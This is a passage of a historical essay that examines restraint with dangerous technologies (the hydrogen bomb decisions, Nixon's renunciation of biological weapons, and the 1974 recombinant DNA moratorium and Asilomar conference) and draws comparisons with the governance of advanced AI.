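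Truman's announcement may well have prompted this order. But the Soviet Union had also just tested its first atomic bomb, after concentrating on it for several years, and was likely to turn to the hydrogen bomb soon anyway. We cannot tell from the sequence of dates whether, without the announcement, the order would have come a few months later, much later, or never.

During the debate of October 1949, McMahon warned that the Soviets might have given the Super top priority, but they had not. Oppenheimer told Alvarez that the Soviets would build it only if the Americans did, but they had been researching it since 1946, which makes this doubtful. They had reacted to American work all along, but what alarmed them in 1945 and 1948 was secret research that they knew about through spies. A public promise not to build the Super might therefore not have reassured them, especially as the GAC wanted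 to continue with the booster. Soviet leaders could easily have seen the booster's fusion experiments as proof that the promise was false.

A decision that July also fits Sakharov's view. The council of the Soviet weapons laboratory, KB-11, considered a large fission bomb much like the one Bethe suggested to the Americans. This was roughly the GAC's alternative to the Super. The council's members thought this bomb could compete with the Sloika in power, but they refused to let it replace the hydrogen bomb because fusion promised almost unlimited energy. They developed the fission bomb as well but never tested it.

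### Whether they needed an American example

York's most probable history holds only if Soviet physicists would have been slow to find the two-stage design without an American test to show them that it existed. He thought that the Mike test had shown them this, but the Soviet documents suggest that the Bravo test did.

When Beria heard about Mike, he told the scientists to do everything they could to finish the Sloika. He did not ask them to look for a different design. After the Sloika worked, the government ordered a more powerful version in November 1953, and Goncharov says this order sidetracked the theorists. Some had been looking for a two-stage design since before Mike. In January 1954, Sakharov and Yakov Zel'dovich sketched one that used hot gas from an atomic bomb to compress a second unit, but many of their colleagues doubted it would work.

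News of the 1 March Bravo test changed this. The explosion was so powerful that the Americans must have found an effective design. Soviet physicists had just concluded that the original Super, which they called the Tube, could not work, and they knew that a single-stage bomb like the Sloika could not be made so powerful, so only a two-stage bomb remained. Within about two months they realised that radiation from the first stage could compress the second.

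Soviet scientists had, in a sense, known about this for years, because the documents Fuchs delivered in 1948 described using radiation to compress a small amount of fusion fuel. But they chose a simpler way of igniting the Tube and kept Fuchs's scheme as a backup that nobody analysed. This supports York's belief that having the relevant information was not enough, and that learning of a success elsewhere led people to re-examine it.

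The delay might have been shorter than York supposed. The design of January 1954 already had two stages and lacked only the right way to carry energy between them, so the Soviets might have found it without Bravo. They had also learned a great deal from building the Sloika. Wellerstein and Geist dispute the common American view that it was a dead end, and note that an early Soviet drawing of a two-stage bomb shows an atomic bomb and a Sloika inside a heavy box. Since York assumes the Soviets would have built the Sloika whatever the United States did, they would have had this experience in his alternative histories too. A Soviet two-stage test in 1956 seems about as plausible as one in 1958.

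### The proposal to postpone Mike

By 1952 the United States had an untested hydrogen bomb design that its physicists expected to work. That April the State Department set up a Panel of Consultants on Disarmament, chaired by Oppenheimer. *Minutes of Meeting With the Panel of Consultants on Disarmament* for 6 May shows that the members present included Vannevar Bush, who had directed American military research during the Second World War, and Allen Dulles of the CIA. The panel urged the government not to go ahead with the test, code-named Mike. Bush wanted to use the delay to seek an agreement with the Soviet Union that neither country would test a hydrogen bomb. Bush said at Oppenheimer's security hearing in 1954 that the test had ended the chance of the only kind of agreement he thought possible at the time.

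A ban on research would have been almost impossible to verify. In the early years, a few theorists with pencils and calculating machines could do most of the work, and the Soviet group that invented the Sloika had about five members. Only inspectors with access to every laboratory could have looked for such a group.

A test of a powerful bomb was much harder to hide. After the Sloika test, Bethe, Fermi and two other physicists studied the fallout and worked out how much enriched uranium the bomb contained and how much of its energy came from fusion. A government that cheated in secret would still have had to test the weapon before it could rely on it, and the test would have exposed the cheating. Fermi and Rabi had counted on this when they proposed their pledge.

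It would have been hard to decide what to ban. The Americans wanted to keep testing fission bombs and boosters, but it was unclear whether the Soviet Sloika counted as a booster. Bethe called it "a big boosted fission weapon", while the Soviet government announced it as a hydrogen bomb. An agreement would therefore have needed a limit on total explosive power or on the energy from fusion. The Soviets were planning to test the Sloika in March 1953. If the limit allowed the Sloika, they could keep developing the bomb that later helped them find the two-stage design. If the limit banned it, they would have had to give up their most advanced weapon while the Americans kept a better design, ready to test.

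The proposal did not get as far as these questions. The device was almost ready, and Robert Lovett, the Secretary of Defense, told other senior officials to forget the idea and destroy any papers about it. He had some reason to worry about how such papers would look, because accusations of disloyalty were then common in Washington. The Mike test went ahead on 1 November, days before the presidential election.

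An essay in The New York Review of Books argues that the two governments may have missed "a great opportunity for workable arms control", and that neither ever asked the other whether there was an alternative. Because neither asked, it is hard to judge whether the opportunity existed. Stalin was still alive in 1952, and if Sakharov was right about him, he would probably have refused or used the delay to catch up. But postponing the Mike test by a few months would have done the United States little harm, since Mike was not a usable weapon, and would have shown whether Stalin was willing to talk. The United States also gave up the chance to ask his successors, who took over in March 1953, before the Soviet Union had tested any thermonuclear device.

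### How long the United States could have waited

By York's figures, the United States could have delayed its all-out effort from January 1950 until August 1953 and still tested a two-stage bomb within five months of the Soviet Union. It could have safely waited those three and a half years because it had many more fission bombs and could build new weapons faster, and because the Sloika test would have given it more than two years' warning of the Soviet two-stage bomb.

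Truman could not have known most of this. Without a working design, nobody could say whether a crash programme begun later would take three years or ten. American intelligence agencies could not tell him that Soviet leaders had yet to order a hydrogen bomb or that their first one would be a Sloika. A careful President with the same evidence might have expected either that a long delay would be harmless or that it would be disastrous.

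He also had little reason to expect that a successful American hydrogen bomb would shorten the American lead. The committee in *AI 2027* counts the months it would lose by slowing down, much as McMahon did. But in 1954 the United States lost part of its lead by going ahead, because Soviet physicists learned from the Bravo test that a better bomb design was possible.

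## Restraint by a head of state: biological weapons, 1969–1970

In November 1969 President Richard Nixon gave up biological weapons, which spread disease among people, animals or crops. He overruled the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who wanted to keep them, and did not wait for the Soviet Union to do the same. In January 1950, by contrast, the President had let work go ahead on a new weapon that the Joint Chiefs wanted. The United States has not gone back to making biological weapons, although the Soviet Union secretly built a much larger programme after Nixon's decision.

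### The weapons and the policy for using them

By the late 1960s the US Army had stocks of seven agents for use against people. Jonathan Tucker lists them in *Biological warfare*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology of Ed Regis's book *The Biology of Doom*. Anthrax and tularemia were meant to kill. Brucellosis, Q fever and Venezuelan equine encephalitis usually leave people too ill to fight. The other two agents were toxins, or poisons produced by living organisms. Botulinum toxin is lethal, and the staphylococcal toxin causes temporary illness. The Army kept bomblets and spray tanks filled with these agents in refrigerated storage at Pine Bluff Arsenal in Arkansas. *President Nixon's Decision to Renounce the U.S. Offensive Biological Weapons Program* (Tucker and Mahan, 2009) describes the other two main sites, a research laboratory at Fort Detrick in Maryland and an open-air testing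 ground at Dugway in Utah.

Biological agents decay, so the Army had to keep replacing them. Each year it replaced 16 tons of wheat rust, a fungus that destroys crops, at a cost of $800,000. Yet the country had not settled when it would use any of these weapons, and in October 1969 National Security Council staff wrote that there was no "comprehensive or coherent national policy" on chemical and biological warfare. The United States had promised not to be the first to use lethal biological agents, but it had kept the option of using incapacitating ones first. Any use required the President's permission.

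The lethal part of the arsenal was small. Rear Admiral Frank Vannoy, who spoke for the Joint Chiefs during the review that followed, said the country had no militarily significant quantities of lethal agents. Keeping a full capability would therefore have meant expanding the programme.

### Laird's review

The challenge to the weapons came from Melvin Laird, the Secretary of Defense, whose department owned them. On 30 April 1969 he wrote to Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, that the administration would face growing criticism in Congress over chemical and biological weapons. He asked for an early review by the National Security Council, the body in which the President meets his senior advisers on defence and foreign policy. Kissinger ordered the review on 28 May in National Security Study Memorandum 59 (NSSM 59).

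The study was due on 5 September, but the Defense Department was late with its contribution. Laird watched the work closely, according to summaries in the Office of the Historian's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*, a State Department collection of documents. He told the assistant secretary responsible that he wanted to be consulted as the papers were drafted, and added by hand that he had requested the study himself. He withdrew a departmental paper that favoured the weapons and stopped production during the review. The Army could no longer replace stock that decayed, so any further delay was a disadvantage for those who wanted to keep the weapons.

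Nixon's science adviser was Lee DuBridge, who had opposed the Super twenty years earlier as a member of the General Advisory Committee. *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs* (Wampler, 2001) summarises a memorandum DuBridge sent Kissinger on 22 October. The President's Science Advisory Committee had studied biological weapons that summer and recommended that the United States renounce them, stop buying material for them and destroy its stocks. DuBridge agreed, and urged the White House to publicise such a decision widely because the public had become so cynical about the subject.

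Kissinger chaired a meeting of officials from the interested departments in the White House Situation Room on 30 October. The minutes, the National Security Council's *NSC Review Group Meeting* (1969), list officials from the State and Defense Departments, the CIA, the arms control agency and the science office, among others. The Army had made the weapons and run the trials, but neither it nor its Chemical Corps had its own representative. Vannoy and a colonel represented the military through the Joint Chiefs.

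Kissinger began by sorting the eleven issues in the paper in front of them into three groups: biological weapons, chemical weapons, and the Geneva Protocol of 1925, a treaty against using either in war that the United States had never ratified. He then reduced the biological question to a choice between a full capability, incapacitating agents alone, and research alone. This allowed people to vote against biological weapons without voting against chemical ones.

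The summary his staff prepared for the meeting was hardly neutral. They wrote that the political costs of a full capability would be "unacceptable", and they listed which agencies supported each option. For every option other than defensive research, they wrote that nobody was in favour, except possibly the Joint Chiefs.

Vannoy made the chiefs' case anyway. He described taking an island with an agent that would give its defenders a high fever within two to four days and keep them ill for a week or more. Kissinger asked whether the agent might kill people who were already weak. Vannoy conceded that some children, old people and invalids might die. He had more success arguing that nobody could test a defence without some offensive work, and the final order allowed such research.

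Little was left to settle when the full council met on 18 November. The council's members had already received the revised study, the Interdepartmental Political-Military Group's *US Policy on Chemical and Biological Warfare and Agents* (1969). The State Department's staff had advised the Secretary of State to support Laird. Kissinger had sent Nixon his own recommendations and talked to Laird by telephone. At the meeting General Earle Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, was isolated and gave way. The Office of the Historian describes the discussion as mainly about chemical weapons.

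*The Ban on Biological Weapons* (Ramsden, 1971), an Army major's thesis, reports, drawing on newspapers of the time, that Laird later acknowledged he had needed to overcome the chiefs' opposition. This split between the Secretary of Defense and the chiefs is the clearest difference from 1950. Truman's Secretary of Defense wanted the Super as much as the Joint Chiefs did, so Truman would have had to defy the whole military establishment to stop it, while Nixon only had to side with one part of the establishment against another.

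### The announcement, and the gap it left

Nixon announced the decision at the White House on 25 November. The National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969) put it into effect the same day, without making it conditional on what other countries did. The United States would give up every method of biological warfare, including agents that only incapacitate, and confine itself to research for defence. Laird was to recommend how to dispose of the stocks.

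Nixon promised not to use lethal or incapacitating chemical weapons first, but kept them for deterrence and retaliation. Wampler is therefore mistaken to describe the decision as ending offensive chemical as well as biological programmes.

The order did not mention toxins, so their status was unclear. Living organisms make them, but they are chemicals and cannot reproduce. If they counted as chemical weapons, the Army could keep them. Michael Guhin, a member of Kissinger's staff, reported in December that the stock included 23,000 cartridges of botulinum toxin and a few hundred pounds of staphylococcal toxin, and that the Joint Chiefs thought only the latter worth further research.

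Nixon also gave up toxins on 14 February 1970. The White House explained that making them in quantity would require plants much like those for biological agents, so outsiders would struggle to tell which a plant was producing. Keeping toxins, a minor weapon, would have cast doubt on his promise to give up biological weapons.

### Meselson's part

Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist and Kissinger's former colleague there, had campaigned against chemical and biological weapons for years and had encouraged more than 5,000 scientists to sign a petition about them. According to the Nixon Foundation's *The Biological Weapons Convention Yet Another Nixon Legacy* (2012), the two met by chance at an airport while Kissinger was looking into the subject. The Foundation exists to promote Nixon's reputation, which is a reason for some caution about the anecdote, but other evidence confirms the connection.

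Meselson gave Kissinger studies that described biological weapons as very risky and of limited use. The Meselson CBW Archive's *Nixon Biological Weapons Decision 1969* lists two papers he circulated privately, one on the Geneva Protocol in September 1969 and one on toxins in January 1970. He therefore supplied arguments to Kissinger, who framed the options, before the decisions were made.

It is harder to tell whether Meselson changed the result. Laird asked for the review because of pressure from Congress, the science advisers reached the same recommendation as Meselson, and every agency except the Joint Chiefs agreed with it. Nixon would probably have given up biological weapons without him. Meselson's paper on toxins may have mattered more, since it came out only a month before Nixon decided, when the toxin question was still unsettled. Neither Nixon nor Kissinger mentions the 1969 decision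 in his memoirs, so historians have neither man's account of who persuaded whom.

### Why Nixon stopped

The best-documented reason is that officials doubted that the weapons were militarily useful. Kissinger's staff wrote that lethal agents were good only for attacking whole populations and had "no clearly defined military utility". They were particularly bad for retaliation, because the United States would need time to notice a biological attack and more time to strike back, and the enemy would then take days to fall ill. Vincent McRae, of the White House science office, thought commanders would choose such weapons only in rare circumstances. Ramsden concluded from unclassified sources that problems of this kind ultimately decided the matter, and documents released since then support his conclusion.

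Nuclear weapons made the loss of biological weapons easier to accept. Kissinger asked Vannoy why a country already using nuclear weapons would also need germs. Vannoy said it would depend on how much destruction one wanted, and gave Western Europe as an example. Kissinger asked whether an epidemic there might spread to Eastern Europe. According to his speechwriter William Safire, Nixon said the United States would answer a germ attack with nuclear weapons.

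Vannoy's better argument was that if a strict agreement one day limited nuclear weapons, the United States might face a strong Soviet biological capability that it could not match. This came closer than anything else in the minutes to describing competitive pressure. But it depended on an agreement that did not exist, so it gave Nixon little reason to keep the weapons in 1969.

Fear that cheap weapons would spread probably played some part in the decision. Kissinger asked whether a country could acquire biological weapons before nuclear ones, and everyone at the October meeting agreed that it could. The United States gained little from a weapon of mass destruction that almost any industrial country could afford, and had a lot to lose if others adopted it. Tucker finds it plausible that Nixon wanted to persuade such countries that biological weapons were not worth the effort. However, Kissinger's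 staff did not list this concern among the arguments for any option, so it may have mattered less in 1969 than later accounts suggest.

The government took up the question when it did because of public disgust. In March 1968 a nerve gas test at Dugway went wrong and killed thousands of sheep (Tucker gives 3,000, Ramsden more than 6,000). The gas was a chemical weapon, but the public and Congress made little distinction between chemical and biological weapons. A law restricting the transport and open-air testing of such agents took effect on 19 November 1969, the day after the National Security Council met (Interdepartmental Political-Military Group, *Annual Review of US Chemical Warfare and Biological Research Programs*, 1970).

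Nixon also saw a chance to gain credit. The day after the announcement, he had Kissinger tell the White House staff that his predecessor, Lyndon Johnson, could not have achieved this because Johnson lacked the confidence of the people and of world leaders. Thirty-five of the 43 Republican senators signed a letter praising the decision.

Giving up biological weapons may also have helped the administration keep chemical ones. The United States had about 30,000 tons of chemical agents, and its forces were using tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam despite heavy criticism. Laird had wanted since the summer to stop officials using the term "chemical and biological warfare", which linked the two programmes. Nixon's order abolished the term and exempted tear gas and herbicides. Tucker suggests that Nixon gave up biological weapons partly to deflect criticism of the war while remaining free to modernise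 the chemical arsenal, which the Pentagon considered more important. The exemptions show that the administration was protecting tear gas and herbicides, but they don't prove that it gave up biological weapons for that purpose.

All these reasons applied whether or not the Soviet Union stopped too. This helped the people who wanted to stop, because they knew almost nothing about what the Soviet Union was doing. Edward Proctor of the CIA told the October meeting that his agency had no information on Soviet plans for biological warfare, and that its other information on the subject was ambiguous at best.

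### What made the halt last

The Army destroyed its stocks in 1971 and 1972, including more than 200 pounds of anthrax, and Nixon turned much of Fort Detrick over to cancer research. Ronald Spiers of the State Department had estimated that going from research to production would take two to three years from scratch. A later president would have needed money and time to rebuild the arsenal, while a scientist who changed his mind about secrecy in 1939 only had to send a paper to a journal.

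Few people with any power wanted the weapons back. The military still had chemical and nuclear weapons, and had never given biological ones much priority. Kissinger had remarked in October that this lack of interest was a kind of tacit arms control. Ramsden found no publicised military opposition after Nixon announced his decision. No group campaigned for biological weapons in the way that others had campaigned for the Super.

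A treaty then turned the President's order into an international obligation. Britain had proposed a ban on biological weapons alone in July 1969, while the Soviet Union wanted chemical weapons included. The Soviet Union accepted the narrower ban in 1971, and both were among the countries that signed the Biological Weapons Convention on 10 April 1972. The convention, which came into force in March 1975, forbids countries to develop, produce or stockpile biological and toxin weapons.

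The convention has no inspection system. American officials had expected this to be a problem, since Vannoy had told them that without site visits they had "zero capability" to find out whether a country was producing such weapons. But William Cargo of the State Department pointed out that verification would matter less if the United States had already limited itself to research. Since the United States was going to stop production anyway, even an unreliable Soviet promise would be a gain. This reasoning made the treaty possible, but it also meant that nobody could catch a government that broke it.

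American compliance was imperfect too. In 1975 a Senate committee under Frank Church discovered that the CIA had kept a small stock of agents and toxins in defiance of Nixon's order. Wampler's list includes 100 grams of anthrax. The quantities were tiny compared with the Army's old arsenal, and the agency had wanted them for assassinations rather than war. Still, Nixon had the authority to end the programme but could not make every part of his government obey.

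### What the Soviet Union did

The Soviet Union had been working on biological weapons since 1928, and it enlarged its programme at about the time it signed the convention. In 1973 or 1974 (accounts differ), it set up Biopreparat, which looked like a civilian organisation for medicines and vaccines. Much of Biopreparat's work was for the military, including attempts to make microbes more dangerous using the new techniques of genetic engineering.

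Most of what outsiders know about the size of the Soviet programme comes from people who left it. Ken Alibek, who became Biopreparat's first deputy director and moved to the United States in 1992, estimated that the programme employed about 60,000 people at its height, roughly half of them in Biopreparat. He had earlier run a plant at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, which he said could produce 300 tonnes of anthrax in ten months of war. These figures come from one insider and may be too high, but nobody seriously disputes that the programme was far larger than the one Nixon closed.

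In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. Meselson at first found this explanation plausible, but a team he led to the city in 1992 showed that the victims had been downwind of the plant. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian President, acknowledged the illegal programme the same year.

Alibek, who worked in the Soviet programme, wrote that he and his colleagues did not believe Nixon's renunciation and assumed the Americans had hidden their work better. He began his career in 1975, so his account is good evidence of what Soviet weapons scientists believed, but not of why their leaders had ordered the expansion a few years earlier.

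Wampler suggests that discoveries such as the CIA's hidden stock helped motivate the Soviet programme. They may have confirmed Soviet suspicions, but Biopreparat already existed when the Church committee published its findings in 1975. The American order allowed some offensive research, which could have worried Moscow from the start because the same experiment can help design a vaccine or a weapon. Soviet leaders may also have seen an advantage in having a weapon their main rival had given up.

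### Why the United States did not start again

American officials suspected cheating after the Sverdlovsk accident, but they had no detailed account of Biopreparat until Vladimir Pasechnik, the head of one of its institutes, fled to Britain in 1989, two years before the Soviet Union dissolved. So for most of the time the programme ran, the United States did not know how far behind it had fallen.

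Better intelligence might not have changed the policy. Kissinger's staff had written in 1969 that the threat did not require the United States to have its own biological capability, because retaliating in kind would come too late and achieve nothing. A larger Soviet arsenal made defence more urgent but did not make such retaliation more useful. In the 1980s the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of breaking the treaty and spent more on protective research. If the United States had made biological weapons again, it would have broken the same treaty and encouraged other countries to want them.

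Regis calls the renunciation naive and one of the great failures of recent political history, because the Soviet Union and others continued their programmes in secret. Tucker considers this too harsh. He thinks many more countries would have sought biological weapons if the United States had kept them respectable by continuing to make them. Both claims are hard to test, because nobody can count the programmes that governments chose not to start. But the United States had nuclear weapons for deterrence throughout, and Regis's criticism would be stronger if he could point to a loss the United States suffered from Soviet cheating that an American biological arsenal would have prevented.

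### Whether the weapons really were marginal

Nixon's decision shows that a president can close a weapons programme against the advice of his military chiefs, and keep it closed while a rival carries on. It is weaker evidence about stopping a technology that might decide a war if the weapons had little military value, and historians disagree about how valuable they were.

Tucker argues that the official reasons for the renunciation were false. Nixon's statement described the weapons as unpredictable and liable to start global epidemics. But none of the agents in the American arsenal spread from person to person, and large field trials had shown that they behaved fairly predictably. In 1964, by Tucker's account, the United States carried out twenty night-time tests over the Pacific in a series called Shady Grove. In each test, an attack aircraft sprayed a line of infectious bacteria, and five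 tugboats carrying caged monkeys were stationed up to 100 miles downwind. In the largest test, a cloud 32 miles long, large enough to cover a city, travelled more than 60 miles before it stopped being infectious.

Little of this came up at the October meeting. Vannoy did say that biological weapons would be highly effective against civilians, and another official mentioned experiments that showed the same for any air-conditioned building. But McRae told the group that they had little data for judging the effect even on an island. Nobody from the Army's programme was there to answer him. Excluding the Army made agreement easier, but it may also have led the group to underestimate the weapons.

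The trials do not show that the United States needed biological weapons. They measured how many people an attack might infect, whereas Kissinger kept asking what an attack would achieve that nuclear weapons could not. A weapon that can devastate a city adds little if a government can already devastate all its enemy's cities. For a government without nuclear weapons, the same results would have been a strong argument for building a biological arsenal.

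The General Advisory Committee had also argued that existing weapons made the Super unnecessary. Truman was not persuaded, but in 1969 almost everyone around Nixon accepted the same argument about biological weapons. The Oversight Committee in *AI 2027* has no existing substitute for advanced AI.

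## Restraint by a profession: recombinant DNA, 1973–1976

Nixon gave up weapons that few of his advisers wanted, but the biologists who postponed certain gene-splicing experiments in 1974 were keen to do them.

### Joining genes from different species

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different sources. One enzyme cuts the DNA, leaving short "sticky" ends that join easily to any other piece cut by the same enzyme, and a second enzyme seals the joint. One of the pieces is usually a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that a bacterium copies along with its own. Scientists put the enlarged ring into a bacterium, which multiplies and produces millions of copies of the foreign gene.

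The usual bacterium was *Escherichia coli*, some strains of which live in the human gut. Biologists worried that somebody might give it a gene that causes cancer, makes a poison or defeats an antibiotic, and that it would then escape and spread, or pass the gene to other bacteria. Escape was easy to imagine because many of the biochemists entering the field had never worked with dangerous germs. They sucked liquids into glass tubes by mouth and poured bacterial cultures down the drain. When Berg had his Stanford laboratory staff tested, all of them had antibodies to SV40, a monkey virus that can cause cancer in animals.

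By then Berg had stopped one experiment. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) describes how Berg's student Janet Mertz told a summer course in 1971 that she planned to put SV40 genes into *E. coli*. Robert Pollack, who taught the course, contacted Berg to object. Berg at first saw no real danger, but he consulted colleagues and suspended the work that winter.

Berg lost his lead because he stopped while others continued. In 1972 Mertz and Ronald Davis discovered an easy way to join DNA by its sticky ends, but Mertz sterilised her hybrid molecules instead of testing them in bacteria. Stanley Cohen, who worked down the hall from Berg, and Herbert Boyer, in San Francisco, applied the method to bacterial genes, and by March 1973 they had bacteria copying the joined DNA. John Morrow, another of Berg's students, then joined them to copy frog genes in bacteria.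 Berg found out only after the experiment had worked, and was upset to lose credit for a technique his laboratory had done much to create.

### The letter of July 1974

Boyer described the first of these results in June 1973 at a Gordon Research Conference, a small scientific meeting in New Hampshire. Those present voted to write to the National Academy of Sciences, and a smaller majority voted to make the letter public. The two chairs, Singer and Soll (1973), told the Academy that some hybrid molecules might endanger laboratory workers and the public, and suggested a committee to study the problem. The Academy asked Berg to lead it.

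Meanwhile other scientists were asking for plasmids. According to Time's *DOOMSDAY*, some of them planned the same kind of tumour-virus experiment that Berg had given up two years earlier. "I was really shocked," Berg recalled. In April 1974 his committee met at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and agreed to ask for a temporary ban.

The request appeared that July in *Science*, *Nature* and the Academy's own journal. Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists throughout the world to join them in deferring two types of experiment:

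- giving bacteria resistance to antibiotics, or the ability to make toxins, where such bacteria did not already have it;
- joining genes from animal viruses to plasmids or other DNA that copies itself.

The eleven signatories asked colleagues only to weigh carefully any plan to put other animal DNA into bacteria. Morrow's frog experiment, the most exciting result in the field, fell into this category, so the moratorium did not cover much of the most promising work. The signatories also asked for a government advisory committee and for an international meeting early the following year. They admitted they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that some worthwhile experiments might never take place.

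### Why biologists complied

There is no known breach of the moratorium. Grace (2015) points out in *The Asilomar Conference*, a study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, that nobody enforced it. Funders and journals could have punished violators, which may have deterred some, but informal pressure seems to have been enough.

The field was small, and the people who signed the letter were among those best able to do the experiments. They also supplied some of the materials. Boyer's laboratory was a major source of the cutting enzyme, and Cohen had isolated the plasmid that he and Boyer used. Supplying these materials gave them some idea of who was planning which experiments, but only weak control, because researchers could soon buy everything they needed.

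Accepting the request also required little sacrifice. Berg's committee kept the list of deferred experiments short, partly so that others would agree to it, and the promised meeting meant the question would be reopened by a known date. Because the letter appeared in three journals, laboratories received the same request at about the same time, which Szilard's letters and cables had not achieved.

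The claim of "universal" compliance can only cover laboratories whose work other scientists could see. Berg and his colleagues could not have vouched for secret military research programs such as Biopreparat, which the Soviet Union was then setting up.

### Four levels of containment

About 150 people met at Asilomar from 24 to 27 February 1975. Roughly a third were scientists from abroad, and 16 journalists and four lawyers also attended. On the last evening, Berg still saw no consensus. The law professor Roger Dworkin and other speakers then explained what might happen to scientists and their institutions if an experiment hurt somebody. Berg remembered some of the audience turning pale, and thought the session changed the outcome dramatically. Sydney Brenner, one of the organisers, had been warning that the government would step in if the scientists did nothing.

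The organisers stayed up to draft a statement and planned to present it as their own because they expected to lose a vote, but the participants voted anyway and backed it overwhelmingly. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out the principle that the strength of the precautions should match the estimated risk.

| Level of risk | Example of an experiment | Main precautions |
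|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | Joining DNA from species that do not normally exchange genes | No pipetting by mouth, restricted access, safety cabinets for work that makes a spray |
| Moderate | Putting tumour-virus genes, or random pieces of mammal DNA, into bacteria | Gloves, air pressure that keeps germs in, bacteria that grow poorly outside the laboratory |
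| High | Making a virulent human germ resistant to more drugs | Air locks, showers on leaving, filtered or incinerated exhaust air, rigorously tested weakened bacteria |

The main new idea was to use weakened bacteria. If *E. coli* needed a nutrient available only in the laboratory, escaped cells would die, and a careless researcher would do less harm. Biologists had not yet built such bacteria, so experiments that depended on them had to wait.

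Berg and colleagues also listed experiments that nobody should do yet, such as copying toxin genes or DNA from highly dangerous germs. They allowed experiments with tumour-virus genes, which the moratorium had banned, under certain conditions. The new rules were looser than the moratorium for some experiments but covered far more work, including experiments that biologists had been free to do since July.

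The few dissenters included prominent scientists. James Watson, who co-discovered DNA's structure, had signed the 1974 letter and then changed his mind. Cohen also voted against the statement. He remembered seeing only two other hands go up, Watson's and, less certainly, the geneticist Joshua Lederberg's. Another observer counted up to five or six opponents. Cohen said that people had been afraid to disagree, and Boyer called the week a nightmare. If they were right, the vote overstated the level of agreement, though opponents of a measure tend to remember the pressure more vividly than its supporters do.

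The National Institutes of Health (NIH) set up its own advisory committee, which met immediately after the conference and adopted the Asilomar rules for the time being. The committee produced a draft in July 1975, and most of those who wrote to criticise it said it was too lax. The members then compared three versions line by line, voting on each item, and the NIH published the final guidelines in July 1976. Watson recalled that his experiments had to wait a couple of years, so for people working on tumour viruses the halt lasted well beyond the seven months between the letter and the conference.

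### Competition during and after the pause

Laboratories competed intensely, as Berg had learned in 1973. The moratorium made stopping less of a disadvantage, because a laboratory that put off a tumour-virus experiment no longer risked a rival doing it first. There was little competition between governments. Britain was drawing up its own precautions, and no government was pressing its scientists to get ahead before the rules took effect.

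Commercial interest was only beginning, but it was further along than most people at Asilomar knew. In June 1974 Cohen, prompted by Stanford's patent manager, Niels Reimers, filed a description of the technique as an invention. He and Boyer then signed the letter calling for a moratorium, and that November, during the moratorium, Stanford applied for a patent. The application did not violate the moratorium, because it covered experiments they had already done. But it troubled Stanford's biochemists, who in February 1975 discussed with Reimers how it would look to seek a patent while telling other scientists to go slowly. Yi reports that Berg knew about the application before the conference and feared publicity would derail the discussion of safety.

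In April 1976, before the guidelines came out, Boyer founded Genentech with the investor Robert Swanson. Several teams were soon racing to copy the gene for insulin. Early in 1977 Axel Ullrich, a researcher in San Francisco, used a plasmid that still lacked its final certificate, thinking the NIH had cleared it. His team discovered the mistake on 4 February but kept working with the bacteria for about a month, and later destroyed them. An observer in Boyer's laboratory wrote that among the young scientists there "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules".

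This was a minor breach of the guidelines rather than the moratorium. It still suggests that compliance was easier to get in 1974, when the rules were short and nobody was close to a product. Genentech found a lawful way around the guidelines. Using natural human insulin DNA would have required a laboratory with the strictest containment, so the company had chemists build the gene from scratch, which the guidelines did not cover. It had bacteria making insulin by September 1978.

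Berg told Grace that Congress later lost interest in banning the research because of the prospect of commercial products. The astronomer Martin Rees suspects that competition and commercial pressure would now make a voluntary agreement like the one in 1974 harder to reach.

### Who set the agenda

David Baltimore, another of the organisers, opened the conference by ruling out discussion of the genetic engineering of people and the use of gene splicing in weapons. Donald Brown, who ran one of the working groups, had consulted the MIT biologist Ethan Signer. Signer proposed discussing eugenics and who should control the direction of research, and the organisers did not invite him.

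The sociologist Sheldon Krimsky argued that this left participants assessing only the hazards of experiments they wanted to do, and ignoring commercial use and deliberate misuse. He also suggested that the organisers refused to publish one working group's disagreement at length because visible division might have encouraged outsiders to take control. Yi places Krimsky and the scholar Benjamin Hurlbut among critics who think the conference reduced an ethical and political question to a technical one. The historian Susan Wright found related complaints at the NIH's public hearing on its guidelines, where some speakers wanted the public to have more say and others worried about private companies that the guidelines would not bind.

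Matthew Meselson, who had helped make the case against biological weapons in 1969, was not at Asilomar. Cobb (2025) argues in *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* that he would have improved the discussion of these weapons. One working group called for a treaty against altering microbes for military purposes, despite Baltimore's ruling.

The organisers replied that they had three days to address an urgent question: whether planned experiments might make people ill. Berg wrote that the other issues were far off and could wait until they were close enough to judge. He and Baltimore both thought the conference succeeded because it kept to scientific matters, and Baltimore added that scientists felt unqualified to settle moral questions for everybody else. This is a fair defence of leaving out the genetic engineering of people but a poor one of leaving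 out commerce, because Stanford had applied for its patent three months earlier and the drug company Eli Lilly, a major maker of insulin, had sent a representative.

The narrow agenda probably also made agreement possible. If the conference had tried to settle who should own the technology, the participants might still have been arguing when scientists stopped observing the moratorium. But the participants stood to gain from the research they were judging, and by excluding most outsiders they made it harder for anyone to tell whether they were acting out of caution or self-interest.

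### What Grace found

Grace studied the case to see whether people can prepare for dangers from AI. She concluded that the moratorium, the conference and the guidelines achieved their immediate aims, largely through informal pressure among scientists. The episode also improved laboratory safety in general. It did not prevent a disaster, because the danger turned out to be very small.

Grace could not say whether the precautions would have worked against a real danger. The geneticist George Church told her that the weakened *E. coli* was hardier than people believed, since it could feed on the remains of ordinary bacteria. Grace also pointed out that halving the rate of escapes helps a great deal if an escape causes stomach ache, but if organisms escape about once a month and the first escape would destroy civilisation, halving the rate delays the disaster by roughly a month.

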